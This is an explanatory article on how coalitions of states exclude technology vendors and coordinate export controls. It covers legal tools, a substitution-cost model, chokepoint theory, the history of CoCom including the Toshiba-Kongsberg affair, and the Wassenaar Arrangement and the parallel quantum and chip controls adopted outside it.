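# Coalitions of states that exclude vendors and restrict exports in technology supply chains

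## What it takes to shut a supplier or a buyer out of a technology

Governments sometimes act together to keep a foreign supplier out of their networks or a product out of a rival's hands. The United States has coordinated such restrictions with its allies since 1949, when the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc began. Later coalitions formed against Huawei, the Chinese maker of mobile-network equipment, against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and against China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The motives range from fear of espionage to the wish to hold back a rival's military, but the range of legal tools is narrower. Nearly all of these coalitions have difficulty because other states can take over the trade that some give up.

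A state can refuse to buy a technology or refuse to sell it. It uses different laws for each, and it needs allies much more for one than for the other.

### Refusing to buy

Vendor exclusion is a rule or decision that keeps a named or described supplier out of a country's networks, procurement or market. The mildest form is a procurement ban, which binds only public bodies. In 2018, for example, the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. A network rule goes further because it binds private companies. A telecoms regulator may forbid operators to build the core of a network with equipment from a high-risk supplier, meaning a vendor that a government or the EU judges open to interference by a foreign state. A rule that describes the vendor by its ownership or its home country's laws, instead of naming it, also covers subsidiaries and successors, but it invites disputes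 about which companies fit the description. A removal order is the most expensive of these measures because equipment that still works must be scrapped and replaced.

A state gets much of the benefit of vendor exclusion on its own. If it fears a back door in its mobile network, it can keep the vendor's equipment out whatever its neighbours do. Allies that also exclude the vendor add to the pressure on it. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that a telecommunications technology gains value as more countries adopt it. Each European government that rejected Huawei's 5G equipment under American pressure therefore made that equipment less attractive elsewhere, including in countries that Washington could not press directly.

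### Refusing to sell

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a control need not be a ban. The United States runs separate programmes for nuclear technology, defence articles and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, *Export Controls*, 2021). The dual-use programme matters most here because chips, telecoms equipment and machine tools are mostly dual-use.

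Export controls are built around a control list, which uses technical thresholds to define the items whose export needs a licence. An exporter can check a product against a threshold, but a manufacturer can also design a product to fall just below it. The American regulations therefore also set licensing policy by destination, end use and end user, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) describes. An end-use control can cover an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in a missile or a military chip plant. A service control covers maintenance, repair and technical help, and it can affect the buyer long after a sale because a complicated machine soon loses its value when engineers stop servicing it.

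The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a US list of foreign companies and other bodies. Exports to them need a licence, which is often refused. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this approach when it tightened controls on Chinese access to chip technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The list needs constant updating because a listed company can buy through an affiliate or a newly founded firm. Such purchases are one form of diversion, the resale or rerouting of a controlled item through a third party to a forbidden user. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that keeps the list, extended its controls to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It later suspended the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025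 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS had added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but it added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026).

These controls would achieve little if a factory in a third country could make the same product with American tools and ship it freely. The foreign direct product rule addresses that gap by extending US export controls to goods that foreign producers make with US technology, software or equipment. Under the version for certain companies on the Entity List, BIS controls a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that itself depends on them. The plant test is very broad in semiconductors, because hardly any advanced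 chip factory runs without some American equipment.

The rule is extraterritorial, meaning that one state applies it to conduct or companies in another state's territory. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, dates the rule to 1959 and finds that it covered military items and satellites for about sixty years without much controversy. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to general commercial trade, which in Teter's view opened "a Pandora's box".

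### Domestic law, bilateral agreement, multilateral forum

Every restriction depends on domestic law, because only national customs services and regulators can stop shipments and fine operators. The United States, for example, can add a name to its Entity List without consulting other governments. A bilateral agreement brings in a second government that controls part of the supply. In 2023, after talks with the United States, the Netherlands tightened its own licensing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. In a multilateral forum, a broad standing membership agrees on common rules, which each member must then write into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with some forty member states, keeps a common control list that includes the items the United States controls for national security reasons. A plurilateral agreement, which a limited group of states makes for a particular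 purpose, falls between the bilateral and multilateral forms.

Governments mix these routes. A large state can threaten foreign companies with its extraterritorial rules and then exempt the companies of any country that adopts matching controls. It can also offer a side payment, which is money, market access, technology or protection in return for joining. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the choice between pressuring companies and pressuring their governments. The coercing state gives up little to pressure a company when compliance hurts the company little and benefits the state a great deal. Pressuring a government loses some of that advantage, but the government can influence domestic firms that the coercing state cannot reach directly.

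### Why one holdout matters

Congress stated in the U.S. Code (2019) that multilateral export controls "are most effective" and that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes two concerns behind this view. The target may find the item elsewhere, and exporters who comply may lose sales to foreign competitors who do not. Both happen at once in backfilling, when one country's controls force its companies to give up sales and a supplier in another country takes them.

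A standard model of demand shows how much a holdout can undo. Suppose a buyer spreads its spending on some input over several suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. Suppliers who together held a share *s* of that spending now refuse to sell. Let σ, which must be greater than 1, measure how easily the suppliers substitute for one another, with a higher σ meaning easier substitution. The buyer's cost of the input then rises by the factor

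(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

In this model, the cost of the input raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term is proportional to that supplier's share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share s refuse to sell, the remaining terms add up to 1 − s of the original sum. Raising 1 − s to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the factor by which the input's cost is multiplied.

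*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this expression for a country's basket of foreign inputs. A σ of 3 falls between the paper's values of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace.

| Share of spending lost | Cost factor, σ = 1.78 | Cost factor, σ = 3 | Cost factor, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.43 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
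| 90% | 19.1 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.51 |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 3, a buyer that loses half its supply pays 41 per cent more. Losing 90 per cent roughly triples the cost, and losing 99 per cent raises it tenfold. If a coalition holds 99 per cent of the supply and a member with 9 per cent leaves, the buyer's cost therefore drops from 10 times its original level to 3.16 times, although the coalition still holds 90 per cent of the market. As substitutes improve over time, σ rises, and at 6 the loss of 90 per cent of supply adds only 58 per cent to the cost.

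The formula also applies to vendor exclusion, but here the cost falls on the state imposing the restriction. If a country bans a vendor that receives half of the spending by the country's operators, their costs rise by the same 41 per cent when σ is 3. The states that bought most from a vendor therefore lose most by excluding it, and a coalition may have to compensate them.

All of these numbers hold only if the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged and can produce as much as the buyer now wants. In the short run that is often false. A memory chip maker with a full order book cannot, at any ordinary price, supply a buyer who has been cut off elsewhere. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) model this situation in *Economic Power in International Trade*. In their model, prices stay fixed, a buyer who loses one supplier turns to the others in proportion to past purchases, and suppliers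 ration what they have, so some of the lost trade is not replaced. The resulting input shortages leave production idle, and the damage can be far worse than the formula implies. They also let a little trade continue on every severed link, on the ground that no sanction stops all trade.

Over a longer period, the estimate overstates the harm instead, because new suppliers enter and the target develops its own supply. Even existing home production reduces the harm considerably. Clayton and colleagues' full measure accounts for this production. With their parameter values for goods, if a country buys 30 per cent of an input abroad and loses 90 per cent of those supplies, its overall cost rises by about 10 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the foreign basket alone.

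### Chokepoints and the power they give

A coalition has the best prospects where *s* is close to 1 and substitutes are poor. Such a place is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that so few suppliers can perform that they can deny it to others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave the idea its current form. It argues that economic networks grow unevenly. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and scale makes the largest intermediaries cheaper, until most traffic runs through a few hubs. States later find that they can use these hubs, which companies built for efficiency.

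A state that controls a hub can gather information from whatever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give the necessary orders. The United States could collect intelligence from internet companies on its soil, but it had no comparable institutions for ordering them to cut other states off. SWIFT, the messaging service through which some 11,000 financial institutions arranged payments by 2016, has its headquarters in Belgium, so Washington needed European agreement to act through it. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to coordinate, which is the basic reason for a coalition on the selling side. The need for agreement can cause resentment. When the United States reimposed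 sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of them aimed at foreign firms, the French finance minister Bruno Le Maire objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

Farrell and Newman tested the theory on finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only as another area where it might apply. They also say it does not apply to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. In *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that the theory explains who has leverage but largely leaves out how firms and government factions inside the target state turn pressure into a decision.

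Some technology supply chains fit the theory well at certain stages and badly at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of supply for inputs to AI with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. US antitrust agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, scored 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, cloud computing 1,410, and the use of frontier AI models about 1,150. On these figures, a few governments could withhold the lithography machines, while a joint refusal to supply cloud services would have to bind many more companies. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scored close to 9,800, and China dominates its supply.

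Akimitsu adds that losing the input entirely is a greater danger at such a point than paying more for it. The input usually makes up a small part of the finished product's cost, so even a steep price increase barely raises that cost. The substitution formula is consistent with the greater danger of losing supply, since its factor goes to infinity as *s* approaches 1.

Economists have tried to measure what a state can demand by threatening to cut off another. Clayton and colleagues call a state that can coerce others through its economic network a hegemon, and define its power as the loss a target would suffer if cut off. A target will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than that. In a related *Econometrica* article, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show how a hegemon gains by threatening several relationships at once. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* estimates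 from 2019 trade data that the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the foreign financial services a target country uses, whereas Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. If the American side's share fell from 90 to 80 per cent, it would lose a very large part of its financial power. China would not gain an equal amount, because a small alternative supplier can free a country from one hegemon without making it dependent on another. These estimates group all goods together, so they cannot show a chokepoint as narrow as a single machine or mineral, and they rely on elasticities that are known to be hard to estimate.

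The target may also be able to retaliate. In Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025), a coercer's leverage grows with its share of the target's imports, especially in sectors where trade is hard to redirect. Once the target threatens to retaliate, leverage depends on how unequal the two sides' dependence is. Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulated cutting off trade between each of 3,160 pairs of countries and found very unequal dependence. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. The United States lost proportionally less than each of its 79 partners, and China lost proportionally less than all but one of its own. However, the simulation covers a complete break in trade between two economies, which a coalition restricting one technology usually hopes to avoid.

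Potential targets build alternatives before they are cut off. After 2014 Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues think helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. In their model, a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. They also used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to economic pressure. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of specific technologies to China, and Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by spending more on research and development. Companies have reasons to tell investors that they obey the law, so the evidence of compliance is weaker than the evidence that the controls led firms to look for substitutes.

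## CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, coordinated Western restrictions on trade with communist countries for 44 years. The United States, Britain and France worked out its main features in secret talks, and other European governments joined the discussions before they ended in November 1949. The committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its founding members also included Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the membership to 17.

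CoCom had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to attend its meetings or obey its decisions. The fullest official account is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would start to debate the embargo.

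### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

The committee kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members argued mainly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and machine tools, and rarely about weapons or reactors. Most of the disputed items were embargoed. Members could export some others up to a quota, and could sell a third group without a quota if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

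The members reviewed the lists every few years. Governments sent in proposals at least four months ahead, responded to one another's, and then negotiated in two rounds until all agreed. By one estimate that OTA reproduced, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The members cut it from 265 to 170 between March and August 1954, and it stood at 149 in 1976. The number of entries is a crude measure of strictness, since a single entry can cover one alloy or a whole class of computers.

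A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception at the weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the sale by objecting. The rules allowed 18 days for a decision, with extensions, and the United States missed the deadline most often because several of its departments had to agree first. Members approved most requests, refusing 12 of the 1,380 they considered in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. It also made more than a third of the requests that year. American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for 63 per cent of the value of the exceptions approved that year.

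These counts make the embargo look looser than it was. In 1976 the members approved 84 per cent of the cases but only 36 per cent of the value. Governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved, presumably in some cases because they expected a refusal. The most awkward cases often never went to the committee in Paris. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it dealt with other governments directly. A member could also invoke its national interest and ship the goods despite a veto, which by one US official's count happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

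CoCom depended on each member's customs service, police and courts for enforcement, and it could not punish a government that ignored its rules. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, according to Wrubel (1989) in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. As a safeguard, the importing country's government certified that goods had arrived and would not be re-exported without its approval. But the system still relied on exporters to report their own sales and on governments to pass the cases on. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, written in the early 1980s and released in 2008, describes this reliance as perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

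An honest applicant could lose out, as in a 1976 case that Wrubel recounts. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French firm was already selling similar machines there, and took the case to CoCom. The French had never sought approval for their sales and did not admit to them. Without that admission, the committee found no reason for an exception and rejected the request.

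### How Washington brought its allies in

The United States had great economic leverage over Western Europe when the embargo began. In 1949 it gave the region almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, explicitly tied aid to the embargo by providing for the United States to cut off assistance to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc.

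The United States never cut off an ally's aid under the act. It let the President continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and when CoCom had approved a sale as an exception, he could cite that approval as justification. OTA therefore warned against treating the absence of cutoffs as evidence that nobody broke the rules. The act may have deterred some sales through publicity, because the State Department published an annual report to Congress listing the countries, products and values involved.

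By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East exceeded American aid, and American leverage was fading. The members stayed in CoCom anyway because they all wanted to keep weapons technology from the Soviet Union, and some found other uses for the committee. Japan could point to the CoCom list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it for ships or aircraft that it preferred not to sell. Some West German officials valued CoCom as a check on Japan, which they thought would otherwise be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe. Firms also watched their foreign competitors for illicit sales, for purely commercial reasons.

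### The China list

During the Korean War the members set up a separate committee for China and North Korea, which set stricter export limits for them than for the Soviet Union. This difference, known as the China differential, outlasted the fighting. Its obvious weakness was that the Soviet bloc could buy goods that China could not and send them on. Britain, which had Hong Kong and its long-standing trade with China to consider, announced in May 1957 that it would apply the same limits to China as to the Soviet Union. Other members followed, and the differential ended that year, although the United States kept its own much broader embargo on China until 1971.

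Britain's break moved the members down to the list on which they already agreed and did not damage the main embargo. In 1979 West German officials told OTA that CoCom might well disintegrate if it began to favour China over the Soviet Union. In 1985 the members did agree to handle exceptions for China faster, as the US National Academies recorded, and the committee survived. Easier sales to China cost no member any business, which may be why a differential in China's favour caused so much less trouble than the earlier one against it.

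### Two pipelines

The United States twice tried to stop a Soviet pipeline by asking its allies to restrict more exports than CoCom's rules required. In November 1962 it sought a ban on exports of wide steel pipe, which the Soviet Union needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. American officials took the proposal to NATO because they knew Britain would not accept it in CoCom. West Germany, which depended most on American protection, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling the pipe. OTA found that the ban delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

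The second, far more serious dispute began in December 1981, when President Reagan responded to the declaration of martial law by Poland's communist government by barring American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* put its planned capacity at 35 billion cubic metres a year. West German and French utilities had already signed contracts for the gas. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European firms were to supply. Those firms still had other sources. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, the Commerce Department's specialists argued that only broader controls could block or delay the project.

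In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the decision, arguing that the Soviet economy was extremely vulnerable to Western sanctions and that Europe risked depending on Soviet energy. European governments saw the decision as an American attempt to give orders to companies on their soil about contracts already in force. The European Community (1982) formally called on Washington to withdraw the rules.

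France went further and ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of an American company, to ship its compressors. The United States responded by imposing export bans on Dresser France and on Creusot-Loire, a French company accused of helping with the shipment, according to a news report from that August in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. British, Italian and West German companies also defied the sanctions. Reagan lifted them in November 1982, before any court had ruled on their legality, according to Cogswell's law article on the dispute. The Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

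The foreign subsidiaries and licensees were under American pressure, and some might have given in if their governments had not made compliance impossible. In the same years, those governments agreed to tighten the controls they shared. In 1982 CoCom held its first high-level meeting since its founding, and it held others in 1983 and 1985. According to the National Academies, these meetings led members to tighten some licensing and enforcement procedures and to take up the diversion of goods in transit. The allies objected to a broader kind of restriction. The pipeline sanctions were meant to punish the Soviet Union over Poland, whereas CoCom existed to keep militarily useful technology out of Soviet hands. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, observes that American officials generally wanted broader and deeper limits on Eastern trade than their allies did.

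### Milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard

CoCom's worst known leak involved that kind of technology. In 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked a small Japanese trading firm to find machines that could cut large ship propellers. The trading firm approached Toshiba Machine, which was about half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. The Soviet buyers wanted the computer controllers to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, and said openly that they needed better equipment than CoCom's rules allowed.

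Toshiba Machine sold four machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg supplied the controllers for about $2 million more. Each machine was two storeys high and could move its cutting tools along or around nine axes at once, so it could carve the curves of a propeller blade. CoCom's limit was two axes. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting a two-axis model, and Toshiba Machine added that it was for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Neither country's customs service could inspect the equipment closely enough to detect the false claims. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

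According to the best-documented account, the deal came to light after a dismissed employee of the trading firm threatened to expose it unless Toshiba paid him, and in December 1985 wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the case together from other clues. Norwegian police later established that Kongsberg had illegally sold more than 100 controllers to the Soviet Union since 1974. Most of them could handle three axes, one more than the rules permitted. In *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Wicken (1988) judges that these did little for Soviet industry. In his view, the few serious violations occurred partly because Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy. Many European engineers also regarded the CoCom rules as protection for American industry and felt little obligation to obey them.

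#### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

Some American politicians claimed that the new propellers had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. By that estimate, the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up the loss. Other estimates of the damage ranged so widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion, that it is hard to give any of them much weight.

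Wicken collected several reasons for doubt. Soviet submarines had been growing quieter since the 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers thought their noise had halved about every three years. At that rate, noise would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without a sudden breakthrough. Most of a nuclear submarine's noise probably came from its machinery, not its propeller. The Oscar class, which Norway's defence chief counted among the quieter new types, appeared in 1981, before Toshiba Machine had delivered anything. The Soviet Union had also learned about American tracking methods from the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer.

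Soviet engineers could probably design quiet propellers and finish them by hand, as American yards still largely did. The machines let them make more of these propellers, and much faster. That was a real military gain for a navy with about 300 submarines, but a smaller one than Congress had been told.

#### Punishment and reform

The Reagan administration opposed sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg because it feared that allies would retaliate or lose interest in CoCom. American firms that relied on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against sanctions. Congress passed sanctions in 1988 after considering much harsher bills, some of which would have shut out the whole Toshiba group. The executive order of that December (National Archives, *Executive Orders*) barred US agencies for three years from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg or the two subsidiaries involved, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading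 Company. The import ban covered only the subsidiaries, and both measures had exceptions.

Japan and Norway had acted long before. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading Company and charged its manager. Norway's government also proposed a law that would raise penalties, cover services and technology as well as goods, and extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. Norway had employed only six export-licensing officials, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. Nearly three years after the scandal, Japan's export controls were far more rigorous than ever before, according to a study published by the National Academies.

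The reforms came quickly because no member disputed that such machines belonged under embargo. American anger also had other sources, including the trade deficit with Japan. Wicken also finds that the Pentagon office in charge of technology security publicised the case to protect strict controls, which industry and many in Congress wanted to relax.

### Neutral countries and re-exports

Toshiba Machine shipped directly to the Soviet Union, but smugglers more often sent goods through countries outside CoCom. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were important routes for diversion. They also made some listed products themselves, which made them a clear example of the holdout problem. Neutrality kept these governments from joining a Western embargo openly, so the United States sought quiet arrangements. Switzerland accepted limits on its strategic exports to the East in the Hotz-Linder agreement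 of 1951. OTA described Swiss and Swedish cooperation in 1979 as informal and somewhat unpredictable. Both governments avoided sales that would provoke a serious confrontation, but neither wanted a formal commitment.

Washington's own re-export rules were a stronger instrument. A foreign company, wherever it was based, needed US permission to resell controlled American goods. No other CoCom member claimed such a right. Allies resented the rule as an infringement of their sovereignty, and French firms complained that slow American licensing delayed their sales and helped their American competitors.

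Congress later added a reward to the pressure by directing the President to certify CoCom members and cooperating non-members whose controls met certain standards. With few exceptions, American exporters would then need no licence to sell to certified countries. By 1991 the United States had not certified any country, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), so governments that had tightened their laws in the hope of this benefit had not received it.

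### What the embargo achieved and what it cost

The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Exceptions became much harder to obtain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States stopped approving them for the Soviet Union. Neither trend measures how much the embargo held Soviet industry back. The CIA estimated in 1982 that the intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union acquired. Soviet engineers copied what they could not buy, and their main series of large computers followed IBM's 360 and 370 models. Copying saved research costs, but it kept them behind the original makers and left them without the makers' support.

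Most estimates of the lag cover single technologies, such as the year's delay to the oil pipeline or the disputed seven to ten years in propellers. They are also hard to turn into a measure of CoCom's effect, because the Soviet economy was bad at spreading the new technology it had. Many European and Japanese officials told OTA that things would be different without CoCom, "but not much". Their own governments would still have controlled military technology, and the Soviet Union had too few exports to pay for much more Western equipment. Defenders of the embargo replied that the Soviet Union made most of its technological breakthroughs with Western help and would have been a more formidable opponent without the controls.

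The National Academies estimated in 1987 that national security export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by about 188,000 jobs. The estimate includes controls that the United States imposed beyond CoCom's. Only 124 of the 214 categories of goods on the US control list in the late 1980s matched CoCom's, so American companies also lost sales that their allied competitors were free to make. In 1991 the Academies concluded that multilateral controls would have a modest economic cost, mainly from lost direct sales to the target countries, but that the cost could be substantial if the United States continued to act alone.

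The 1987 study encouraged those who wanted fewer controls, but the Toshiba affair then weakened their campaign, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reports that in January 1988 the 16 members at the time agreed both to tighten enforcement and to shorten the list of controlled goods.

### Why it ended

OTA had written in 1979 that the members would agree on an embargo of military technology as long as they saw the Soviet Union as a threat. That view began to change in 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and in May 1990 the United States itself proposed large changes to the lists. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments were trying to help Russia build a market economy while CoCom still treated it as a target. In 1992 they began to bring the former Soviet republics into talks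 on export controls. European governments had little reason to keep giving Washington a veto over their sales to countries they now regarded as partners.

The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994. They had not yet agreed on a successor, so each kept the existing control list in its national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The Arrangement gives no member a veto over another's exports.

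## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the controls agreed outside it

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. They included Russia and several of its former Warsaw Pact allies, so the new body brought together governments that had run the CoCom embargo and governments it had targeted. It has had 42 participating states since India joined in December 2017. China and Taiwan are not members, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

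The founders wanted governments to be open with one another about arms sales, and to prevent any state from building up a destabilising stock of weapons. They also ruled out controls "directed against any state or group of states". Like CoCom, the Arrangement is not a treaty. Its members keep a munitions list with 22 categories and a dual-use list with ten categories, from special materials to aerospace.

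Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and the other members cannot veto it, as CoCom members could. Every six months, members exchange information on their deliveries to non-members of eight types of major weapon, such as tanks and warships. They also report refusals to license dual-use items. A member that approves a sale essentially the same as one another member refused in the previous three years should tell the others within 60 days.

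### How an item reaches the list

One member starts a proposal by drafting a technical definition of the item. The members then consider whether countries outside the Arrangement can supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether the definition is clear and objective, and whether another export control regime already covers it. Their specialists negotiate the wording and the thresholds in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs. The plenary, the annual meeting of all members in Vienna, adopts the changes, usually in December. Each member then has to write them into its own law.

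Every Wassenaar decision requires consensus. If one delegation does not agree to add an item, the item stays off the list and its sponsor must wait until the following year to try again. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston estimate in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Putting agreed changes into domestic or EU law is also slow. The EU's update for the 2025 changes took effect only on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB. Britain planned to bring its version into force on 1 December, according to the government notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*.

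### Russia's objections since 2022

The plenary of late 2022, held nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the chair reported that work on the lists had "progressed". The chairs of the next two plenaries reported that members had "updated and improved" the lists, but most of the changes were small. During 2022 and 2023, members proposed controls on several advanced technologies, and the Russian delegation objected.

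*Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Commission, 2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour, which made agreement difficult. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the blocked proposals or check Russia's reasons. The public account comes largely from governments that oppose Russia, though their later decision to adopt the same controls separately fits that account well.

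Russia has not blocked every change to the control lists. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, which Japan chaired, the members revised existing entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. None of the changes the chair named concerned quantum computers or advanced chips. The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, with South Korea in the chair.

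### The same controls, adopted separately

Wassenaar members decide the common list by consensus, but each can control more items under its own law. Several governments therefore began to adopt matching controls without a Wassenaar decision, an informal approach that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one".

Quantum computers were an early case. In 2023 Spain began to require licences for machines with at least 34 qubits, the basic units of such a computer, if their error rates were low enough. Britain and Canada adopted the same threshold in the first half of 2024. The number puzzled researchers, and the British government declined to explain it, citing national security. Several governments are unlikely to have chosen 34 independently. When the United States followed in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other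 Advanced Technologies* (2024) referred to "broad technical agreement" among international partners.

The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), covered quantum computers and their components, some equipment for making advanced chips, and machines that print metal parts. It also covered the technology for gate-all-around transistors. These are the switches in the newest chips, and their controlling electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current. Exports to every country need a licence. Officials presume approval for a group that contains most other Wassenaar members, presume refusal for China, Russia and other countries of concern, and judge the rest case by case. The list does not single out any country, which made it easier for partners to copy, since most of them cannot write controls against one named country.

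The US Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception that lets American laboratories keep sharing quantum technology with employees from China and similar countries if they report on it every year. Without this exception, its export rule would have disrupted research in the United States.

#### The licence exception

The rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls, which lets companies ship an item without an American licence to countries that control it on equivalent technical terms. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

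The first version of the table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 6 September 2024 and listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. All eight qualified for certain machines that etch circuits into chips. Only Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for the cooling systems that quantum computers need, and only Italy and the United Kingdom for metal-printing machines. BIS added Denmark and Finland on 17 September and changed Japan's entries the same day. Norway followed on 1 November, according to a later BIS table.

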